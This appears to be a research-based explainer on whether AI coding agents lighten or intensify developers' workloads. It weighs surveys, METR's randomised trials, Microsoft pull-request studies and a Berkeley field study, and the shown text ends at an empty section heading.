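# Do AI coding agents intensify or lighten developers' workloads?

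## What would it mean for coding agents to lighten or intensify a developer's work?

AI coding agents are software that carries out whole programming tasks. A developer describes a goal, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent writes code, runs commands and edits files to reach it. Agents came into wide use during 2025, and by the middle of 2026 most professional developers worked with one. People disagree about how agents have affected developers' workloads. Having an agent write the code should leave developers with less to do, but they still have to tell it what to build, watch it and check the result, and they may take on more tasks in the time they save.

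### A developer's week

Writing code takes up less of a software developer's job than outsiders tend to assume. A change to a program starts with design, when someone works out what the software should do and how its parts should fit together. Developers then write the code and test it by running the program, often through small auxiliary programs, to see whether it behaves as intended. A colleague then reviews the change. After release, developers maintain the software for as long as anyone uses it, fixing bugs and restructuring old parts. Alongside this work, they attend meetings, plan and handle support requests.

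*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, before agents were common, about how they had divided the previous working week among 16 activities. Meetings and communication took the most time, at about 12%, followed by coding (11%), debugging (9%), design (6%) and code review (5%). The other eleven activities, such as security compliance and documentation, took up the rest. Only 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

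Other estimates differ mostly because researchers define "coding" differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects figures of 11%, 16% and more than 60%, the last of which includes debugging and restructuring. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that they spend 29% of a regular week writing code and 17% in meetings. Under the narrow Microsoft definition, a tool that wrote every new line instantly would save developers about a ninth of their week, or less if the new code took longer to check.

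Much of the checking happens through pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a team's shared codebase, often hosted on GitHub. In code review, someone other than the author reads the pull request before it is merged and may comment, ask for changes, approve it or refuse it. The 100 respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) spent a median of about three hours a week on code review, though a few spent as many as 16. 47% expected to spend more time on it in five years, and 23% expected to spend less. Since every pull request makes work for at least two people, a tool can save the author time but take up more of the reviewer's.

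### What an agent does that earlier tools did not

Code completion, which GitHub Copilot brought into mainstream use, suggests the next line or block as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores it. A chatbot can produce longer pieces of code, but with a basic chatbot the developer has to paste the code into the project, run it and report back what went wrong.

An agent runs the code and reports back the results itself. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that runs in a loop with access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. A surrounding program sends the model the task description. The model replies, usually with a request to use a tool, such as one to search the codebase, edit a file or run the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the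 record of the exchange and queries the model again, until the model's reply marks the task as complete. To build a feature, an agent might look for the relevant code, edit it until it compiles, then run the tests and fix whatever fails. Some agents also open a pull request, which human developers then inspect, refine and integrate (*Testing with Coding Agents*, 2026).

The developer's remaining work is supervision, which means directing the agent, watching its progress, stepping in and checking its results. Supervision includes action approval, which is deciding whether to let the agent run a command, read a file or take another step. Some developers approve every action by hand, while others let the agent work in the background until it produces a finished pull request. Long unattended runs seem to have been unusual in professional work, at least in the first half of 2026. Developers interviewed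 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks when the software was in production use, and these took the agent a "few dozen seconds to a minute". An agent working on a prototype might run for 20 minutes or more.

The distinction between the tools is also changing. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that Copilot has gained an agent mode and that other editors now ship agents as core features, and it describes the developer's role as shifting from driver to reviewer. Studies of "AI tools" from 2024 and 2026 may therefore concern rather different work, even where the product has kept its name.

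### How many developers use agents

The highest figure comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. Between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it reweighted the answers to correct for factors including familiarity with its products.

A slightly earlier survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower use of agents. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,100 respondents used agents at work in late April, up from 31% in 2025, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The lower figure may be partly because the sample included students, executives and academic researchers as well as developers. The survey also found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

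The site's much larger annual survey is more useful for measuring time spent. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. About a third of daily users spent four hours or more with it, according to the company's summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), and 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. Comparisons with earlier years are shaky because, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, respondents are self-selected and the question about AI changed in 2026.

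Agents also leave traces in the code, such as configuration files and co-author lines. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces in February 2026 and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted agents. In April, a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), put the share at 72% to 76% among projects started since the end of August 2025. The share was only 26% to 33% among older projects, where much paid work happens. Developers can switch the traces off, so the true shares may be higher. But many of the new projects are about AI agents, and their developers are probably keen users.

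### Hours, pace, range and mental demand

Workload is the total demand of a job. It has four parts that can change independently: hours worked, pace, range (the variety of tasks), and mental demand, or cognitive load (the mental effort a task takes). Pace is how much a person gets done in the hours worked, which studies of developers often approximate with throughput, the number of pull requests in a given period. Work intensification is a rise in the effort demanded per hour, so a developer's job can become more intense even if their hours stay the same.

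Agents can save developers time without lowering their cognitive load. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a survey inside JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found that technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours in the past week. In the same group, 51% reported that agents had lowered their cognitive load and 31% that agents had raised it. The correlation between hours saved and the cognitive-load rating was only 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired," one respondent wrote. Likewise, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 agent users by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), half of respondents both agreed that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

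The range of work that developers took on also shifted. Agarwal and colleagues collected 44 descriptions of work that people had done only because they had an agent. More than a third (36%) involved an unfamiliar codebase, language or area, and a quarter involved tasks that the respondent would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. Only one of the 44 described work that would have happened anyway, just more slowly.

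Anyone asked how many hours an agent saved has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. If the work would not have been done otherwise, the saving does not free up that time. For example, saving ten hours on an internal tool that no one would have built without the agent does not shorten the developer's week by ten hours.

Felt workload, which people report themselves, needs to be separated from measured workload, which comes from timed tasks, activity logs, or physical and behavioural tests. In a randomised trial that Agarwal and colleagues cite, developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Reported time savings can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes surveys by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a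 week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a single year. It seems unlikely that the tools got that much worse. Developers may have got used to them and changed what they compare against, or different people may have answered. Measured workload is also incomplete, because a log can show that someone merged eight pull requests by five o'clock but not how tired they were.

### Less work per task, more work per week

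A simple identity shows how a developer can truthfully report both relief and overload:

load = number of tasks × (time directing or writing + time checking)

In a hypothetical example, a developer completes ten tasks a week by hand, each with three hours of writing and one of checking, for a total of 40 hours. With an agent, each task takes one hour of directing and an hour and a half of checking, which takes longer because the code is unfamiliar and there may be more of it.

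| Week | Writing or directing | Checking | Total | Share spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks by hand | 30 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours | 25% |
| 10 tasks with an agent | 10 hours | 15 hours | 25 hours | 60% |
| 16 tasks with an agent | 16 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours | 60% |
| 20 tasks with an agent | 20 hours | 30 hours | 50 hours | 60% |

If an agent cuts each of a developer's ten weekly tasks from four hours to two and a half, the developer gains 15 hours a week. At sixteen tasks the gain disappears, and at twenty the week is ten hours longer than before, even though each task is still quicker. So a trial that times individual tasks can't show whether agents lighten the job. That also depends on how the number of tasks changes, which is determined as much by employers and how much work developers want to take on as by the tool.

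Time per task will also vary. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) made some small edits by hand because describing the change to the agent would have taken longer. After repeated failed corrections, one found it "mentally much less taxing to just code it up manually". For tasks like these, directing the agent and checking its work takes more time or effort than writing the code, so a developer who can recognise them in advance will do better than one who delegates everything.

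The identity also doesn't specify who does the checking. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a colleague does all of it. By hand, the author spends 30 hours writing code for ten tasks and the reviewer spends 10 hours checking it. With an agent and twenty tasks, the author spends 20 hours directing the agent and the reviewer spends 30 hours checking its work. The author's load falls by a third and the reviewer's triples. In practice, authors usually check some of the agent's work before they submit it, so the split will be less stark, but a survey of authors alone could miss much of the added work. The sum also counts every hour equally. If an hour of checking tires people more than an hour of writing, a 40-hour week with an agent is harder than one without.

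There are three positions on how agents affect workload. The first is that agents lighten work, because directing and checking take less time than writing did and the number of tasks doesn't rise enough to use up the time saved, so developers have shorter or easier weeks. The second is that agents intensify work, because tasks multiply and spread into new areas until the week is at least as long as before and more tiring. Researchers at Berkeley reported a pattern like this in a field study at a technology company. The third is that agents mostly move work from writing to checking and from authors to reviewers, so the total may change less than what the work consists of and who does it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed engineers twice about AI assistants in general, partly supports this third position. In the first survey 80% said they spent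 less time writing code, and in the second 82% did. Reviewing code was the only activity for which the average answer leaned towards more time, and it leaned only slightly, although the researchers had expected a larger shift towards checking.

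## Do developers finish a task sooner with AI?

All three positions depend partly on how long a task takes with an agent. In early 2025, experienced developers working on code they knew well took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. A year later, developers like them were probably finishing tasks sooner with it. It is unclear how much sooner, because many of the most enthusiastic AI users did not take part in the main experiment that tried to measure this.

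### The 2025 trial

The 19% slowdown mentioned earlier comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), used real work, whereas most earlier experiments had given developers an artificial exercise. The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it.

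Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add that they wanted to work on anyway, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens, reported their own working time and earned $150 an hour. Their reported time included time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's own time.

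Because the task list existed before random assignment, developers couldn't make AI look good by using it only for tasks that suited it or by splitting one job into several. Studies that count pull requests don't have this protection.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On a plain comparison of averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer, but the coin had happened to give AI slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a statistical model that separates the effect of one factor from that of others:

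log(time taken) = a + b × (AI allowed) + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, and e^b − 1 is the proportional change in time when AI is allowed, for tasks of equal forecast difficulty. The estimate was 19% more time, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The slowdown could therefore have been very small or about twice the estimate, but the data don't fit the large saving that everyone had expected.

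The developers took about 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had forecast an average time saving of 24%, and after the study they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers' time forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They seem to have known roughly where AI would do best but badly overestimated how much it helped overall.

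### Where the extra time went

Becker and colleagues watched usable recordings of 74 tasks and labelled what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time (roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task), and waiting took 4% (roughly 5 minutes).

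Developers threw away some of the AI code they had checked. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said it often needed major changes. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the solution by hand.

Another participant, the only active maintainer of a project that imitates much of a web browser, later described doing nine tasks with AI and ten without. The agent kept breaking conventions that were obvious from neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to check each new test and adjust the prompt. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong and need a restart. Trying to get the agent to do all the work became a sort of game, which made repetitive jobs more engaging, though the maintainer doubted that it made them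 faster. The tasks without AI were mostly just sitting down and coding. The added engagement may partly explain why slower work felt quicker.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them more on familiar kinds of task. The projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was unreliable. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to keep older software working.

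Six explanations for the slowdown looked unlikely, most of them possible faults in the experiment. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor can't account for the result. Cheating was rare. Developers used AI in three of 54 recordings of tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Unfinished tasks also seem an unlikely cause, since developers who finished every task they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI. When Becker and colleagues timed tasks from the recordings instead of developers' reports, the result was almost the same. The models were not out of date for early 2025.

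The evidence on the other ten was mixed or missing, but some of them directly concern workload. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast size of the task. This could be chance, and longer code isn't necessarily more useful, but some developers said they had added improvements they would otherwise have skipped. Part of the extra time may therefore have gone into extra work. But AI slowed the developers who reported such additions less than it slowed the rest, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

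Developers may also have traded speed for ease. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. A task that takes 19% longer could still be lighter if it is less tiring, but the researchers didn't measure effort, so there are only scattered comments on this from the trial.

Inexperience with the tools is harder to rule out. AI appeared to give a speedup of about 25% to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use. Then a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours, and adding that person's tasks reduced the apparent speedup to roughly zero. With 16 people, one correction can overturn a subgroup result, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any of the subgroup results.

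Unreliable output remained a common complaint in 2026. Agarwal and colleagues collected 67 answers about how people had lost time when working with agents, and 49% described wrong or low-quality output. Another 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned verifying the result.

### Why earlier trials found large savings

In earlier trials, developers finished much sooner with AI. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and paid more to those who finished faster. Those with an early version of GitHub Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Only 70 people finished, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%.

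Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task, adding a message-logging service to a fake product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of code. Engineers with three AI features for completing and editing code were about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was again wide.

These tools were not agents and were weaker than the ones in METR's trial, so better technology can't explain the larger savings. The work was also different. Both trials set a self-contained exercise in code unfamiliar to the participants, who were done once the automated tests passed. METR's developers knew their code intimately, and their changes had to fit into a huge project and satisfy a human reviewer. AI probably saves more time when it supplies knowledge the developer lacks. One METR participant, using an unfamiliar feature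 of the version-control system Git, guessed that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

In the 2022 trial, the gap between felt and measured speed ran in the opposite direction. Participants with Copilot estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%, which Peng and colleagues treat as an underestimate of the 56% they measured. Participants without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also gave an average estimate of 35%, so the figure seems to reflect prior expectations more than memory of the task. METR's developers also changed their estimates little, from an expected saving of 24% to a remembered one of 20%. Self-reported savings, including the ten hours a week in Agarwal and colleagues' survey, could therefore be too high or too low.

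### The second experiment

METR began another trial in August 2025, when developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some small and recent. As before, developers described each task in advance, and METR randomised whether they could use AI on it. METR (2026) published the results but warned that the data gave "an unreliable signal".

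| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the estimates mean that a task taking 100 minutes without AI took the first group 119 minutes with it in early 2025, and took returning developers 82 minutes some months later. But both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled the released data and found an overall time saving of 6%.

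The main problem was that a growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. These developers expected the most from AI. If their expectations were even roughly right, the measured time saving is too small because they were missing from the study.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose this developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. AI would cut the total time from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the other nine, the experiment would show no saving.

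METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. The lower pay probably increased both kinds of selection, which would make the time saving look smaller still. It also makes the results harder to compare with the first trial's, because the two rates may have attracted different people.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is, and the study would again underestimate the time AI saves.

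Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. AI looks slower than it was if a developer counts the whole wait toward one task, and faster if they count only the minutes spent typing instructions and forget the time lost switching between tasks.

Developers also told METR that their finished work differed when they used AI, such as in code quality or the number of tests. Extra tests take time to produce, so the measured times would understate how much time AI saves on equivalent work, while worse code would lead them to overstate it. Some developers said they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit what agents do well. Time saved on those tasks may be worth less than the same time saved on work they would have chosen anyway.

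METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This seems right, since the largest known biases all lower the measured saving. How much they lower it is much harder to judge. TFD found a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, against 5% on the rest, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the top of the observed range. Those assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour high savings, but the estimate still can't account for tasks that shrink from 20 hours to two, because developers kept those out of the data.

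### Two newer studies of agents

In a small industrial robotics experiment from the second half of 2026, an AI agent saved engineers no time except on one highly repetitive job, writing the movement routines between every pair of a robot's positions. For *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), four engineers at one company spent two full days, eight weeks apart, on realistic tasks, half of them with the agent and half without. On the second day, they swapped which kinds of task they did with the agent.

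Confidentiality rules barred the engineers from using cloud models, so the agent ran on a model that fitted on the company's own server. The robots also used a niche programming language. The result is therefore weak evidence about developers who use the strongest models on ordinary software, but it does suggest that learning to work with an agent takes time. The engineers' solutions improved between the two days, after they had practised and the researchers had reconfigured the agent, and experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. The engineers also delegated everything, including trivial changes that would have been easier to make by hand.

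*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an online study, had participants complete an initial task and then extend the same code. Coding agents improved accuracy on the first task but left participants with a poorer understanding of the code. The agents did not improve accuracy on the extension, though participants still preferred having them. The study focused more on accuracy than on time, but a developer who doesn't understand earlier code will probably have to spend time learning it before changing it. A trial that stops timing at the end of the first task would not count that time.

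### Speed on the tasks people give to agents

Since developers had become reluctant to work without AI, METR tried to estimate how much time AI saves from records of ordinary work, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. It estimated the time spent by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the staff member had typed at least one message.

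The seven people were an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks with AI. METR treats the figures as a soft upper bound. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones and tended to be too high. People also give agents the work they expect agents to do well. One staff member assessed eight pull requests and said they wouldn't have done three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the estimated time by hand. The method can also miss time spent checking code, because 20 minutes of reading without typing may add nothing to the total.

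Even an accurate speedup figure would apply only to part of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours, four times as fast as by hand, and spends another four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast overall.

The staff member with the highest figure kept an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR suspects that trials that time tasks one by one understate how much AI can help people who work on tasks in parallel. It also notes that the additional tasks may be less valuable.

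METR separated speed from value more directly in a survey of 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It also asked how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers with AI, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needed.

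Both numbers may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Still, a gap between the two medians makes sense if people used AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped.

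### Busy weeks at Microsoft

Company records cover far more people than any trial. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. They compared each engineer's output across different weeks, so differences in skill or role between engineers couldn't explain the result. They also adjusted for time spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it.

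However, a week can be productive because the work is easy. Suppose an engineer spends 25 hours coding in each of two weeks. In the first week, the engineer has five clearly described features to build. Copilot is good at these, so the engineer uses it constantly and completes five pull requests. In the second week, the engineer hunts for a fault that appears only under heavy traffic. Copilot's suggestions don't help, so the engineer stops asking for them and completes one pull request. Because the engineer and the hours are the same, the statistical model attributes the difference to Copilot, even though the engineer might have finished the five features in the first week without it.

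Heilman and colleagues tested for several versions of this problem. Engineers' Copilot use barely predicted their teammates' output, so a shared deadline is an unlikely explanation. The rise was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. The rise also remained when the researchers excluded changes to documentation and configuration files. But the number of files is a poor measure of difficulty, since renaming one function can touch 50 files and a fix that took all week may touch only one. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out easier tasks or bursts of motivation as explanations.

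A later Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), partly shares this weakness. It examined agents that engineers run from a text terminal. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests from January to April 2026 than the researchers predicted from the adopters' past output and the output of non-adopters. That comparison covers the whole period, so it avoids the problem of good and bad weeks, but the engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another and found 50% more merged pull requests in weeks with five or more days of use. They warn that such weeks may contain lighter tasks.

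Randomly assigning engineers to weeks with and without AI would solve this. Heilman and colleagues consider it infeasible now that the tool is so widely used, and METR's recruitment problems suggest that many engineers would refuse.

The Microsoft result also can't show whether engineers used any time Copilot saved to do more work or to go home earlier. Heilman and colleagues deliberately held coding time constant to find out whether each hour produced more, so their estimate excludes any time saved.

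### What a quicker task means for workload

The time developers save on each task determines how many more tasks they can take on without working longer hours. If METR's returning developers did need 18% less time per task, they could complete 22% more tasks in the same hours. If the new recruits needed 4% less, they could complete only 4% more. At least one employer has ordered a doubling of output, which would keep hours level only if tasks took half as long.

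To make the comparison fair, the trials fixed the list of tasks, so they can't show whether developers take on extra tasks. They also leave out reviewers' time. Surveys can similarly miss time spent on other people's AI output. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material doesn't reduce the figure.

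Completion times also leave out effort. Suppose someone supervises three agents for an hour and completes three tasks. Each task took an hour by the clock, or 20 minutes if the hour is divided by three. Neither figure measures how tiring it was to keep track of all three agents at once.

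## Do developers who use AI work longer hours and take on more tasks?

Developers who finish a task sooner with AI mostly seem to start something else rather than stop earlier, often without being told to, and some of the extra work lies outside their old role. It is less clear that they work longer hours. Several studies of developers suggest that they do, but none separates the effect of agents from other changes at work. Better-designed studies of office workers using earlier AI tools found no change in recorded hours and slightly less email outside working hours.

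### The Berkeley field study

The best-known account of people taking on extra work unprompted is *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of Berkeley's Haas School of Business. It describes early results from their study of a US technology company with about 200 employees, conducted from April to December 2025. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

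The researchers observed work on site two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that they had no starting hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work. Ye asked employees what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day.

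People took on a wider range of tasks. Product managers and designers began writing code, researchers did engineering work, and employees across the company attempted jobs they would once have outsourced, postponed or avoided. They described this as "just trying things", but the extra tasks accumulated, and some of the work might previously have justified hiring someone. This also gave engineers more work, because they corrected colleagues' AI-assisted code, coached them and finished their incomplete pull requests. Much of this help happened in chat threads or at someone's desk, so a count of formal code reviews would not include it.

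Work also spread into breaks and evenings. Because starting a task took little effort, people prompted AI at lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded. Some sent a last prompt before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, and some people realised only later that their breaks had become less restful.

Finally, people worked on more tasks at once. They wrote code by hand while AI generated an alternative version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived old tasks because AI could work on them in the background. This gave them a sense of momentum, but they had to keep switching their attention and checking the AI's output.

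Ranganathan and Ye think these habits feed a cycle. AI speeds up some tasks, so people come to expect faster work and rely on AI more. They then attempt a wider range of tasks, which fills the day further. For example, a designer who used to wait a week for an engineer to fix a page layout might fix it with AI in an afternoon. The team then starts to expect same-day fixes, the designer keeps making them, and an engineer has to check each one. This can happen without a manager demanding it. One engineer had expected to work less with AI but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

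Ye was most surprised that people felt differently about single moments than about their work as a whole. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. Looking back, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Someone whose weeks have become harder could therefore still say in a survey that agents are pleasant to use.

The study is much better evidence of how extra work can build up than of how often it does. It covers one firm and has no comparison group, so the researchers can't separate the effect of AI from, say, a growing business or a demanding product launch. The article doesn't include measured hours or the number of employees who showed each pattern. The researchers describe their work as in progress, and no fuller paper seems to have appeared. The study also covers every kind of generative AI, not only coding agents. The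 researchers describe burnout and staff turnover as risks, and they didn't test their proposed remedies, such as planned pauses and batched notifications.

The JetBrains survey also points to a wider range of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that much of the agent use people described was for work outside their usual tasks. Much of that work helped them understand something before it led to any saved code, and some never led to any, so counts of commits or pull requests would miss part of it.

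People sometimes take on a wider role because they have to. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, quotes one who had to take over data science work after layoffs blamed on AI. In a task log, this could look the same as the voluntary expansion at the company the Berkeley researchers studied. Other participants reported no added difficulty, and one said AI had made their work "much easier".

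### Trouble stopping

Some programmers say they find it hard to stop working with agents, though their accounts can't show how common the problem is. Steve Yegge, a developer and blogger who believes AI can make programmers ten times as productive, wrote in February 2026 that coding with it was "genuinely addictive". In *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026), an article from LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, he compares prompting to gambling because the rewards arrive unpredictably. He also describes daily fatigue and suddenly falling asleep after long sessions, and regrets helping set unrealistic standards for the industry.

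Simon Willison, another programmer who blogs about AI, recognised the Berkeley findings from his own experience. He often works on two or three projects in parallel and finds that "after just an hour or two" he has used up almost all his mental energy for the day (Willison, 2026). He has also spoken to people who were losing sleep because they couldn't resist building another feature with "just one more prompt".

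Both are enthusiastic users, so hostility to AI doesn't explain their complaints. But they probably use agents more intensively than most developers, and people who write about their own projects can work on them all night, which an employee with a fixed list of tasks may not do.

The comparison with gambling is also only an analogy, since the research LeadDev cites for it is about gamblers rather than programmers. Rebecca Koniahgari, a technical lead quoted in the same article, has a simpler explanation. She says programmers used to stop when they got stuck or had to wait for a review, but with AI there is always an obvious next step, so they keep going until they decide to stop. That could lengthen sessions even for someone who feels no compulsion.

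### What activity logs and surveys show

Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells tools for tracking software teams, followed more than 500 developers through several AI rollouts. The 15-month study included interviews and a survey of hundreds of engineering leaders, according to Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?* (2026). Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests, and that their commits outside usual hours rose by 19.6%.

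Developers may make more commits in the evening without spending more time working then. Out-of-hours commits rose by 19.6%, while pull requests rose by 27.2%. If total commits rose as much as pull requests, the share made out of hours fell by about 6%. Someone who used to make ten evening commits a month and now makes twelve may be working the same evenings and getting more done. An agent can also commit code while its developer isn't working. But total commits may have risen less than pull requests, in which case work may have shifted towards evenings.

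Multitudes' founder, Lauren Peate, thinks people are putting in longer hours, and told Scientific American that pressure to get more done seemed to be contributing. If so, employers' expectations are part of the cause. Multitudes also concluded that how leaders guide a rollout matters more than the technology, according to LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026). The figures can't separate these influences, and Multitudes hasn't shown that AI caused either increase.

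At the company that ordered a doubling of output, off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11% of recorded events. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) notes that timestamps overstate changes in working hours, because every additional pull request adds a timestamp.

A stronger approach is to compare firms that adopt agents at different times, using later adopters to estimate what would have happened without agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) does this with 300 million work events from 718 firms. The data include calendar entries, which could help measure how long people work each day, but the main results concern output and review.

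In LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026*, 45% of respondents said they were working more hours than a year earlier, up from 38% in the 2025 survey. The share rose most among engineers at staff level and above, from 28% to 53%.

These figures are weak evidence about typical developers, because the report describes the 45% as engineering leaders, whose jobs may be changing in different ways. In the same report, 37% of leaders were doing more technical work, and in the Atlassian survey that InfoQ covered, leaders spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI output. The 45% figure also doesn't show how much longer people worked, or whether the cause was AI agents or something else, such as a promotion or layoffs.

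### Time diaries from the wider workforce

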